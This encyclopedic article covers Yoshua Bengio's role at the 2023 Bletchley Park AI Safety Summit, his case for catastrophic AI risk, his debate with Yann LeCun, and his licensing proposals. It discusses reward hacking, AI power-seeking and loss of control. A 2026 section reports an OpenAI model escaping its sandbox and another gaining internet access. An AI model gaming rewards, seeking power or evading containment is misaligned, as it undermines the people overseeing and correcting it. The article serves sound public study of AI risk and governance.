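# Yoshua Bengio at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

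## The summit and Bengio's appointment

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking site in Milton Keynes. On the second day the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair a "State of the Science" report, a review of existing research on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI models. The review later became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio was already among the most prominent scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the days around the summit he repeated that warning in public and set out how he thought governments should regulate the companies that build the models.

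### Bengio before the summit

Bengio is known for his work on deep learning, the approach behind most current AI, in which a program learns from examples by adjusting the connections in a many-layered network of simple units. In 2023 he was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the AI research institute he had founded. He shared the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hemmadi (2023), in *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*, reported for the Canadian business news site The Logic that Hinton shared Bengio's concern that AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks, while LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, had disputed it.

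Bengio was already interested in the ethics of AI in December 2018, when he helped to steer a declaration of ethical principles for the field. His attention moved to catastrophic risk over the year before the summit, and he signed at least three open letters (Hemmadi, 2023, *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*). One called for a pause in the development of more powerful models, another for giving more priority to the risk of human extinction, and a third for more spending on safety.

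Bengio disputed some of the press coverage of this change. On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he denied ever having said so, to the BBC or anyone else, and wrote that he had been trying to describe a psychological challenge he was working through. In July he testified before the United States Senate. According to Maclean's' *The Power List*, he argued there for international collaboration on the scale of the space programme or nuclear technology. On 24 October, eight days before the summit opened, he, Hinton and 22 other experts released a paper urging governments and large technology companies to act, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

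In October, Bengio also brought together researchers from China, the United States, Britain, Canada and continental Europe at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for what the organisers called the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. He convened the meeting with fellow Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Nineteen people signed the resulting statement, which appeared on 31 October in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, independent audits of the most advanced ones, and the immediate shutdown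 of any system that crossed agreed red lines. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

About a week before the summit, Bengio made his most direct comment on the idea of a scientific report while taking part online in a panel at Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London. He had spent two years leading a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and he told the audience that no organisation had yet been considering safety. He thought the open letters had won plenty of media attention but decision-makers still lacked an evidence-based evaluation to refer to. When a member of the online audience asked about a United Nations agency for AI, the moderator mentioned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has reviewed climate research for governments since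 1988, as a possible model. Bengio said he favoured a similar organisation, and within days he was in charge of a report based on that model.

### The summit

The British government said the summit's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, such as the successors to the models that then ran ChatGPT. Sunak argued that better chips and more computing power were advancing AI at unprecedented speed, and participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the five objectives that ministers had published on 4 September: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint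 research on testing models, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do.

Binding regulation was not a goal of the summit, as Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports. Sunak held that governments should fully understand AI before rushing to regulate it. A week before the summit, his government published its own discussion paper on frontier risks, which drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

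About 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives, academics and representatives of civil society. Two were professors from the Université de Montréal: Bengio and Catherine Régis, a specialist in health law (India Education Diary, *Researchers Uncover Promising Advancements in Enhancing AI Safety*, 2023). China sent its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, although some members of Sunak's party had objected to the invitation.

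The first day consisted of roundtables closed to the press. At the end of the day, the chairs summarised the discussions in a livestream, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a session on the role of scientists. Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, chaired one on international action, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired one on how companies should manage risk as their models grow more capable. The chairs' summaries and participants' comments to reporters make up most of the public record of the day. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, spoke of significant disagreements between countries of the global north and south, and between supporters and opponents of open-source models. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch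 digital minister, likened companies reporting on their own safety work to schoolchildren marking their own homework. Outside the summit, trade unions and civil society groups called the event a missed opportunity, partly because it did not include workers and partly because they thought it favoured speculative future risks over present harms.

A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union, as well as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list. The group agreed a plan for governments to take part in testing new models before and after release, which developers had until then done alone.

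### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, the attending countries agreed a joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration*, which was the summit's main diplomatic result. The UK government published the full text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI amplifying disinformation. They said the risks were hard to predict partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

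The commitments that followed were modest. The countries agreed to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own policies in proportion to the risk, working with others where appropriate. They resolved to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. The declaration explicitly allows for national differences in law and approach, and it contains no timetable for rules and no penalty for a country that does nothing. In their Associated Press report, *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence*, Chan and Lawless (2023) called the declaration an achievement, though "light on details". The scientists at Ditchley Park had gone much further a day earlier, while the declaration contains nothing about extinction, compulsory registration or forced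 shutdown. It did make a shared scientific understanding an agreed purpose, to which the British government could attach a report.

Accounts of the summit give the number of participating countries as 28, 29 or 30, mostly because they count differently. The declaration originally listed 28 countries and the European Union. Chan and Lawless counted only the countries and wrote of 28 nations, whereas Hemmadi included the European Union and wrote of 29 governments. The figure of 30 comes from the statement on Bengio's report that the British government issued the next day. Its list adds only Mexico, without explanation, for a total of 29 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, so later totals for the declaration are one higher.

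### The announcement of 2 November

Sunak announced Bengio's appointment in his closing speech. The previous week he had proposed a global expert panel, inspired by the IPCC, to publish a report on the state of AI science. He now said that "the whole international community has agreed" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*), although the agreement covered only the governments at Bletchley. He added that every country had committed to nominate experts, that the UN Secretary-General supported the plan, and that Bengio had agreed to chair the first report.

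A formal UK government statement of the same day, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), sets out more precisely who had done what. The countries represented at Bletchley Park agreed to support the development of the State of the Science report. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Britain would also provide the secretariat, and an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from participating and partner countries would advise the writers. Bengio and his colleagues were to summarise existing research, without recommending policies, in time for the next summit.

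The UK government's publicity blurred this division. In its press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the government wrote that the countries "have agreed" that Bengio will lead the work. The formal statement is the better guide, and Bengio's account matches it. In *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, a statement published by his institute, Mila, he said he was honoured that the UK government had appointed him. So one government picked the chair and ran the office, and the rest promised support and advisers. This allowed a quick start, but it also left the project more dependent on its host than the comparison with a UN body would suggest.

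In the Mila statement, Bengio said he was encouraged by how seriously governments, companies and civil society groups were taking the issue. He argued that international collaboration had to begin by establishing "the scientific lay of the land". He was more critical in the government's press release, complaining that massive sums had gone into making AI more capable and not nearly enough into protecting the public, through either safety research or governance. The day after the summit, he told Hemmadi that many more governments, including important ones, now understood the risk and had "an informal commitment to do something". The declaration's commitments were indeed informal.

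Shortly before Sunak's announcement, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told Hemmadi that the appointment was an example of Canada's leading role in AI governance. "Yoshua played a big role here," he said. Champagne was not a neutral observer, because Bengio co-chaired his advisory council on AI. In the British press release, Champagne commented on Britain's new AI Safety Institute and Canadian expertise in general but did not mention Bengio.

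### The public record of his words

Bengio spoke in several settings that week, and the surviving records differ a good deal in how much of him they preserve.

| Date | Place and format | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| About a week before the summit | Chatham House, London; on-the-record panel, Bengio online | Transcript from Chatham House |
| 1 November | Bletchley Park; remarks to the Associated Press on the sidelines | Short quotations on open-source models in Chan and Lawless |
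| 2 November | Written comment on the appointment | Text in the UK government press release |
| After the announcement (undated) | Written comment on the appointment | Text from Mila |
| 3 November | London; interview with The Logic | Quotations and paraphrase in Hemmadi |
| 3 November | London; Tortoise Media event | One paraphrased remark in Hemmadi |

The Chatham House transcript is the best source for Bengio's reasoning because it records his answers at length, along with the questions, while the two news reports include only the quotes that journalists selected. He shared the panel with Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute, Zoe Kleinman of the BBC, and Katie O'Donovan of Google UK. Some of them disputed the summit's priorities.

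His part in the closed sessions is harder to establish. Mila's announcement includes a photograph of him on an expert panel at the summit, but the caption omits the panel's subject and the other speakers' names, and Computer Weekly's roundtable summaries do not mention him. Broadcasts add little evidence. Channel 4 News' *AI safety summit* (2023), a seven-minute report dated 1 November, has no transcript, and its description does not name him. The TWIML AI Podcast's *AI Sentience, Agency and Catastrophic Risk with Yoshua Bengio* (2023), a longer conversation about catastrophic risk, came out on 6 November with no recording date, so he may have recorded it before he went to Bletchley.

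## What Bengio said about catastrophic risk, and who disagreed

Bengio worried that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, though he did not think those of 2023 were competent enough to do so. He gave his reasons most fully in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a set of 22 questions and answers from June 2023, and more briefly at Chatham House a week before the summit. His definition of a catastrophe included severe damage to democracy and human rights as well as mass death.

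### Bengio's argument

Bengio started from an unsolved engineering problem. He told the Chatham House audience that nobody knew how to build an AI system that "will behave as intended", whether that meant doing a particular task or keeping to people's values and laws. In the FAQ he explained why this is hard. Developers often train a system to maximise a reward, a numerical score that only imperfectly represents what they want. A system that maximises it hard enough can find ways of raising the score that the developers never wanted. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when someone optimises for it. Bengio gave the example of chatbots, which developers tune on ratings from human annotators. This rewards answers that please the annotators, which are not necessarily true.

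Bengio believed that making a system smarter would not solve the problem, because it could understand what people want without doing it. A system could also come to seek power without being programmed to, because staying switched on and controlling resources help with almost any goal, even one that sounds harmless. He borrowed Stuart Russell's example of people driving gorillas to extinction as a side effect of seeking things like profit.

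He did think some very capable systems could be safe. He was "quite confident" that researchers could build ones that only answer questions and have no goals of their own. But a programmer could easily wrap such a system in software that uses its answers to pursue a goal, as the program Auto-GPT already did with ChatGPT.

His second premise was that AI was advancing quickly. Companies were spending billions of dollars to make their systems more capable, and he thought the competition might be turning into a "race to the bottom" on safety that governments could later join. He had once expected superhuman AI, by which he meant AI that outperforms people across a vast array of tasks, to take between 20 and 100 years. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he cut this to between 5 and 20 years (roughly 2028 to 2043), with 95 per cent confidence. He conceded that fundamental pieces were still missing, especially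 in deliberate reasoning, and that finding them could take decades.

At Chatham House, Bengio described harms he expected to become more likely, including misuse. He thought AI systems, which could not yet program as well as the best people, might do so "anytime in the coming few years" and would then be dangerous in the hands of criminals and terrorists. He said it was already very easy to design toxic chemicals with existing systems. Participants in the summit's roundtable on misuse made more cautious claims. According to the British government's summaries of the first day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they thought GPT-4 and similar models made cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers, and that this risk would grow.

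Bengio also worried about the concentration of power. He argued that any powerful tool helps its owners gain more power, whereas democracy depends on sharing it. If a single country controlled the best AI and then elected a populist government, that government could use the technology for its own political or military ends, and everyone else could lose. He called this a single point of failure. On the day of his appointment, he told Business Insider (*The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI*, 2023) that existential risk was one problem and the concentration of power was "the number two problem".

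Of the harms Bengio listed, loss of control follows most directly from his premises. A perfectly obedient system would still help a terrorist, and it would be even more useful to a would-be autocrat. Solving the engineering problem of control would therefore leave much of his list in place. Bengio accepted this, writing that a recipe for safe AI was not enough without political and social arrangements that stopped people from ignoring it.

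The FAQ also contains a simple formula for the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that act dangerously, whether by design or by accident. Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation does not change much:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic goal.
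- C: if A is true, someone instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Someone who gives even odds to all four statements gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent. Someone who gives A only a 5 per cent chance, and agrees with the rest, gets about 2 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not Bengio's estimates. They show that doubts about timing can lower the result a lot but don't necessarily bring it to zero.

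### Present harms and future ones

Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Chatham House panel that Bengio had made "a very good case" for frontier risks, but she thought the summit's focus was "a bit too narrow". She said that algorithms already affected people's everyday lives and that British regulators probably lacked the capacity to oversee them in their own fields. Governments knew how to fix that, she added, and could begin at once. When an audience member asked what the one big risk was, comparable to planes falling out of the sky, she rejected the premise. Even for cars, she said, society wants low emissions, good seatbelts and sensible parking as well as fewer crashes.

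Other panellists gave examples. Zoe Kleinman of the BBC described a 14-year-old in trouble at school because his teachers thought ChatGPT had written his essay. He denied it but had no obvious way to prove them wrong. She also expected a "very bumpy ride" for office workers. Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute cited a survey of about 4,000 people in Britain on what would help them trust AI. They most wanted laws to make it safe, followed by the right to appeal to a human against an algorithm's decision.

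Katie O'Donovan of Google UK, which had an obvious interest in the matter, objected to discussing AI and democracy in the abstract. She thought it made people forget existing institutions, such as the British rule that election material, whether a leaflet or a tweet, must name its publisher. Innes replied that AI allowed campaigners to test messages on vast numbers of citizens and then send personalised ones, which was different from putting leaflets through doors.

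US Vice President Kamala Harris made the most prominent case for attention to a wider range of risks on 1 November, in a speech at the American embassy in London (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action. But she asked whether it was not also existential for an older man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to be imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted a definition of AI safety that covered the "full spectrum" of risk. At Bletchley the same day, participants in the roundtable on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, used similar language, describing known frontier AI as posing "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and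 equality".

Bengio used "existential" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, while Harris used it to mean the ruin of a person's life or of an institution. Her argument does not depend on the two being equal in scale. The harms she listed had already happened to people, and governments had laws and regulators that could deal with them, so work on them was more likely to achieve something than work on systems that nobody had built.

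Bengio said at the Tortoise Media event on 3 November that governments should address both current harms and catastrophic risks, according to Hemmadi. He had argued this at more length in the FAQ, where he wrote that nobody ignores future sea-level rise just because climate change is already causing droughts. He thought the publicity about extinction had sped up political discussion of regulation in general, and that audits, tests and oversight would help against discrimination as well as catastrophe. Bennett partly agreed, and told the panel that the two sets of problems were "very intertwined".

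The overlap is limited. At Chatham House, Bengio's main proposal for frontier risk was to monitor the large amounts of computing power companies need to train the most advanced models. He admitted that this addressed only part of the problem. It would do nothing for Harris's patient or Kleinman's schoolboy, who need a right of appeal and a regulator with enough staff to enforce it. Bengio was right that concern for one kind of harm does not logically exclude concern for another. In practice, one could still draw attention away from the other, depending on how ministers and officials divide their time, but neither side offered evidence about that.

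### LeCun's rejection of extinction risk

Yann LeCun, Bengio's fellow Turing Award winner, disputed the extinction argument. The Peak's *The godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* recounts that the two had already debated it online in October, after LeCun invited experts who doubted the threat to speak up in a Facebook post. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) quotes at length from an interview LeCun then gave to the Financial Times.

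Yann LeCun called the idea that AI might wipe out humanity "preposterous." "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he said, arguing that if it did, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He said existing models did not understand the world and could not plan or really reason, so the debate was "very premature" until somebody had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat. He thought more capable systems would probably be safe too, because developers could build "moral character" into them.

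LeCun told the newspaper there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in most areas, and he looked forward to it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. But he thought this would take several conceptual breakthroughs. He also saw AI as something people design and can choose to design well. In a later post, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he complained that calls to regulate research implied that developers were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

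Yann LeCun feared a different catastrophe. In a post on 29 October, reproduced by DailyAI, he predicted that a few companies in China and on the American west coast would end up controlling what everyone reads and watches. He wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for rules that would entrench their own companies, and that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Meta, his employer, had built its strategy on releasing open models, though The Decoder judged that he was expressing his own beliefs. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made a similar accusation against big technology companies that week.

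Bengio replied on 2 November, telling Business Insider that LeCun and others were claiming there was no problem, but that neither LeCun nor anybody else knew that to be true. He thought it dangerous to make such claims "without any strong evidence that it can't happen". He also pointed out that LeCun accepted that human-level AI might be a few years to a few decades away, and said he completely agreed with that timeline.

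LeCun and Bengio were closer on dates than they sounded, but they disagreed about what to do in the meantime. LeCun thought serious discussion of the danger could wait until there was a workable design. Bengio thought it had to start sooner, because researchers were already working on the missing pieces and governments take years to act. In the FAQ, he considered the objection that nobody could have written airline safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. He answered that AI was well past that stage, since more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT.

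Bengio's argument relies on control being useful for most goals, not on intelligence producing a wish to dominate. LeCun's examples, including Einstein, do not address this argument. LeCun's proposal to build in moral character also assumes a solution to the problem that Bengio said nobody had solved. But Bengio's case was mostly reasoning about systems that did not exist, and he asked his opponent to supply evidence for a negative. Taken literally, that standard would justify precautions against almost anything someone could imagine.

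Bengio made a better argument in the FAQ, where he distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain". When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he wrote, the sensible response is to investigate the details rather than dismiss the scenario. That supports research and monitoring more strongly than it supports burdensome restrictions. LeCun's argument had a similar problem, because he too wanted governments to act on a forecast of something that had not happened. He predicted that a corporate takeover was inevitable if regulation killed off open AI.

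### What the summit concluded about control

The third roundtable at Bletchley, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the same question on 1 November. The participants thought that existing systems posed no existential risk and that people could control them fairly easily. The systems needed human prompting, generally failed when they had to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. The participants were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that could substantially evade human control, but they found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models. They thought it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier development in the near term.

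LeCun and Bengio could both accept the description of current models. The treatment of future models matched Bengio's view, since it took the lack of evidence as a reason for care. But the *AI Safety Summit 2023* summaries list discussion points agreed with each chair. They record no vote, and the British government published them as the summit's host, not as its own policy. They are most useful now because they include the participants' specific reasons for thinking the models of 2023 were controllable, and anyone can check whether those reasons still hold.

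### The evidence of 2026

Later evidence has weakened the reason about planning the most. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR used a harder set of tasks for the 27-hour figure, so the roughly 400-fold increase is only a rough guide.

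These numbers are less precise than they look. Cotra (2026) explained in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that METR's task set then had few very long tasks and that some of the human completion times were guesses. METR's estimate for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

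A larger limitation is that most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models by trial and error far more easily on such work than on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

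Progress since 2023 fits Bengio's view of the timing better than LeCun's. Bengio said that year that AI might match the best programmers within a few years, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. LeCun's statement that models are "not capable of planning" no longer fits systems that can complete a day's programming. He could still argue that these results don't measure how efficiently a machine learns, which was the point of his comparison with a cat. Bengio's forecast of superhuman AI remains untested, because its earliest date is 2028.

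Bengio had also warned that AI might help to build more capable AI, leaving society less time to adapt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some support for this. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the gain to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reported significant uncertainty about how to interpret that evidence.

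A model's performance on long tasks is little evidence of whether people can control it. Incidents at OpenAI are more directly relevant. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack capability on OpenAI's own scale. Bengio had described similar misuse at Chatham House, although OpenAI's evidence concerned the model's capability and not an actual attack.

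A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described the company's new precautions. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

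The incidents show that a leading developer cannot reliably contain its models, but they fall well short of a loss of control in Bengio's sense. They do not show that a model sought power or tried to survive, and in September people noticed the breach, stopped the work and later resumed it. Bengio had already written in his FAQ that isolating a system from the internet might help but was not a complete answer, because companies make money by deploying their systems widely and because someone could steal or copy the software. An emergency stop inside OpenAI's own data centres has the same limitation.

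OpenAI has been fairly candid about what it cannot yet demonstrate. In September it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and error from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes such rigour as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

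## Licensing, open models and the pace of regulation

Bengio wanted governments to demand proof of safety before letting a company operate, three years before OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration. He outlined most of the scheme at Chatham House in October 2023 and explained the proof requirement in his interview with Hemmadi on 3 November. These were spoken answers, and he left several details open.

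### What Bengio wanted governments to do

Bengio's first step was to have developers register their largest models with the government and report the computing power needed to train them. He thought governments could do this quickly because the next generation of models would cost around a billion dollars to train, which few companies could afford. Regulators would then know which companies to question, though registration would not itself make a model safer.

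Tracking computing power would let the regulator act earlier, before a model had been trained. Developers train frontier models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs). Bengio said only about three companies in the world could make the necessary chips and only a handful could train the models, so governments should be able to track large purchases easily. When the moderator asked whether he would restrict access to that much computing power, he replied that this was the point. For example, he said, officials could examine a sale of 20,000 GPUs more closely before allowing it.

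Monitoring large chip orders only works while dangerous models are expensive to build. Bengio was describing the situation "right now", and the risk formula in his FAQ starts from the possibility that a midsize company could afford a superhuman system within ten years. A regulator looking for orders of 20,000 chips might never notice such a company.

The licence was the strongest part of the scheme. "You have to show that your system is OK," Bengio told Hemmadi. Companies would have to convince independent scientists commissioned by the government. Officials would not have to search for ways to misuse the model themselves, but they would keep monitoring the company afterwards and could revoke the licence. US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced legislation to require licences for high-risk AI systems, according to Fortune (2023).

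Nobody knew how to supply the proof. An audience member at Chatham House asked whether anyone could yet track the harm AI systems might do. Bengio said that for harms that come from AI not following human norms and morals, the answer was "a big no". A regulator would therefore have to refuse every licence or decide what weaker evidence to accept. Bengio expected the regulator to work out thresholds as the science improved, but he did not say what a company should have to show in the meantime.

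Bengio also wanted companies to face greater legal liability for harm. He doubted that a government could make a company devote a fixed share of its effort, such as 30 per cent, to safety, but said "we can scare them into doing it using laws". Licensing can weaken liability, however. Zoe Kleinman pointed out on the same panel that rules let a company say it did everything the government asked. A licensed company could try that argument in court, so legislators would have to make clear that a licence is no defence.

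Bengio told Hemmadi that governments "won't be able to regulate something … that they don't master". Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, and Bengio said Canada needed one too and had the talent for it.

Bengio wanted to start with small steps because treaties take longer than national laws, which can themselves be slow. He thought the European Union's AI Act, still in draft, was moving in the right direction but had taken too many years and did not yet suit frontier AI. He preferred laws that set out high-level principles and left the details to a powerful regulator, like the American agencies for aviation and medicines, which can react quickly when a plane or a drug turns out to be dangerous.

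Bengio did not want the United States and China to settle the rules between themselves, because smaller countries would go unheard and a change of government in either country could undo the rules. He had warned about such a "single point of failure". He argued that a larger group would also find it easier to agree on some principles, such as using AI only for peaceful purposes or for defence. He wanted developing countries to have a say, perhaps through the UN, and independent auditors, academics and civil society groups to share in the oversight. Because such a broad arrangement would take years to negotiate, he wanted national governments to begin without it.

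### What the companies agreed to

The testing agreement of 2 November was much weaker. In the UK government's statement of what the leaders and companies had accepted, developers remain responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments have an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate frontier models, before and after release. They plan to build their own testing capacity, share results with other countries where they can do so securely, and work towards common standards. The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) described the agreement as voluntary. The agreement has no approval stage and no penalty for a company that refuses a test or releases a model after failing one.

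Bengio's proposal and the agreement differ most on who must prove that AI is safe. On the first day of the summit, the scientists and officials at Roundtable 8, chaired by Angela McLean, had taken a position close to his. According to the summary in *AI Safety Summit 2023*, they held that "the burden of proof on safety should remain with the vendors of AI" and that the scientific community should design the tests. The agreement instead describes safety as a "shared responsibility", particularly between those who develop a system and those who deploy it.

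This matters most when a test is inconclusive, as many were likely to be, since testers in 2023 could establish so little. Under Bengio's licence, the company would have to wait until it had satisfied the scientists. Under the agreement, it could release the model, and a government with doubts would have to find a specific danger and persuade the company to act on it.

Other roundtables had also gone further than the agreement. Participants in Michelle Donelan's session on company safety policies called those policies "just the baseline" and said they did not replace government standards and regulation. Licensing was on the agenda of Roundtable 6, on national policy, but the published summary neither recommends nor rejects it.

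Even governments and guests that welcomed the testing plan had reservations. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the UK government's press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives present, praised testing before release but warned of entrenching a handful of companies, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued in remarks carried by Virgin Radio Dubai that nobody could ever test complex algorithms exhaustively, so above all developers had to act fast when problems appeared. Her point counts against relying too heavily on any test before release, including the one Bengio wanted for a licence, but it strengthens his case for monitoring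 companies afterwards and being able to withdraw permission.

### The case for waiting

A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He said this was because his government had a presumption in favour of innovation as a matter of principle, and because it was hard to write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He planned to build expertise inside government first, and had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety. Companies had given the taskforce privileged access to their models.

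Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the practical argument "overly bleak". In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he replied that Sunak was ignoring much recent research into how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks.

Bengio agreed with Sunak that governments knew too little, and he welcomed the British institute, but they differed over what a government could usefully do before it knew more. Sunak's argument is strong against detailed safety standards, which officials could easily have got wrong in 2023, but much weaker against registration. A government can require developers to report that a model exists, or ask who is buying 20,000 GPUs, without understanding how the model works.

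Elon Musk reportedly took Sunak's side. Two sources said he told participants on the first day that governments should not rush to legislate, according to the report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai. He suggested that companies using the technology were better placed to discover problems and could pass their findings to legislators. He also spoke on the record of "concern that governments could jump the gun on rules", DW's *AI* reports, although in the same interview he called AI one of the biggest dangers to humanity. Companies do see problems first, but they may not report the ones that would cost them money. Musk owned xAI, so he was not a neutral judge of whether they would.

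François-Philippe Champagne was more open to licensing but unwilling to go first. He told Hemmadi (2023), in *Champagne explores Canadian AI safety institute, touts country’s role on ‘transformative technology’*, that he would look at what like-minded countries were doing. Any licensing would probably need international coordination, because no country could insulate itself from the risks. He accepted much of Bengio's reasoning about proof, and compared AI developers to aviation and nuclear companies, which have to ensure their products are safe and cannot leave the checking to government. Bengio's plan to begin with national measures was meant to avoid every minister waiting for the others, with no one introducing a licence.

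Other critics wanted regulation but thought licensing was the wrong kind. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, responded to the week's events with *A Third Way on AI* (2023), which criticised the summit's focus on self-regulation by companies. It also criticised the talk of licences, quoting the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who thought licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". Mozilla's Mark Surman likewise argued to the US Senate that a restrictive regime would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers".

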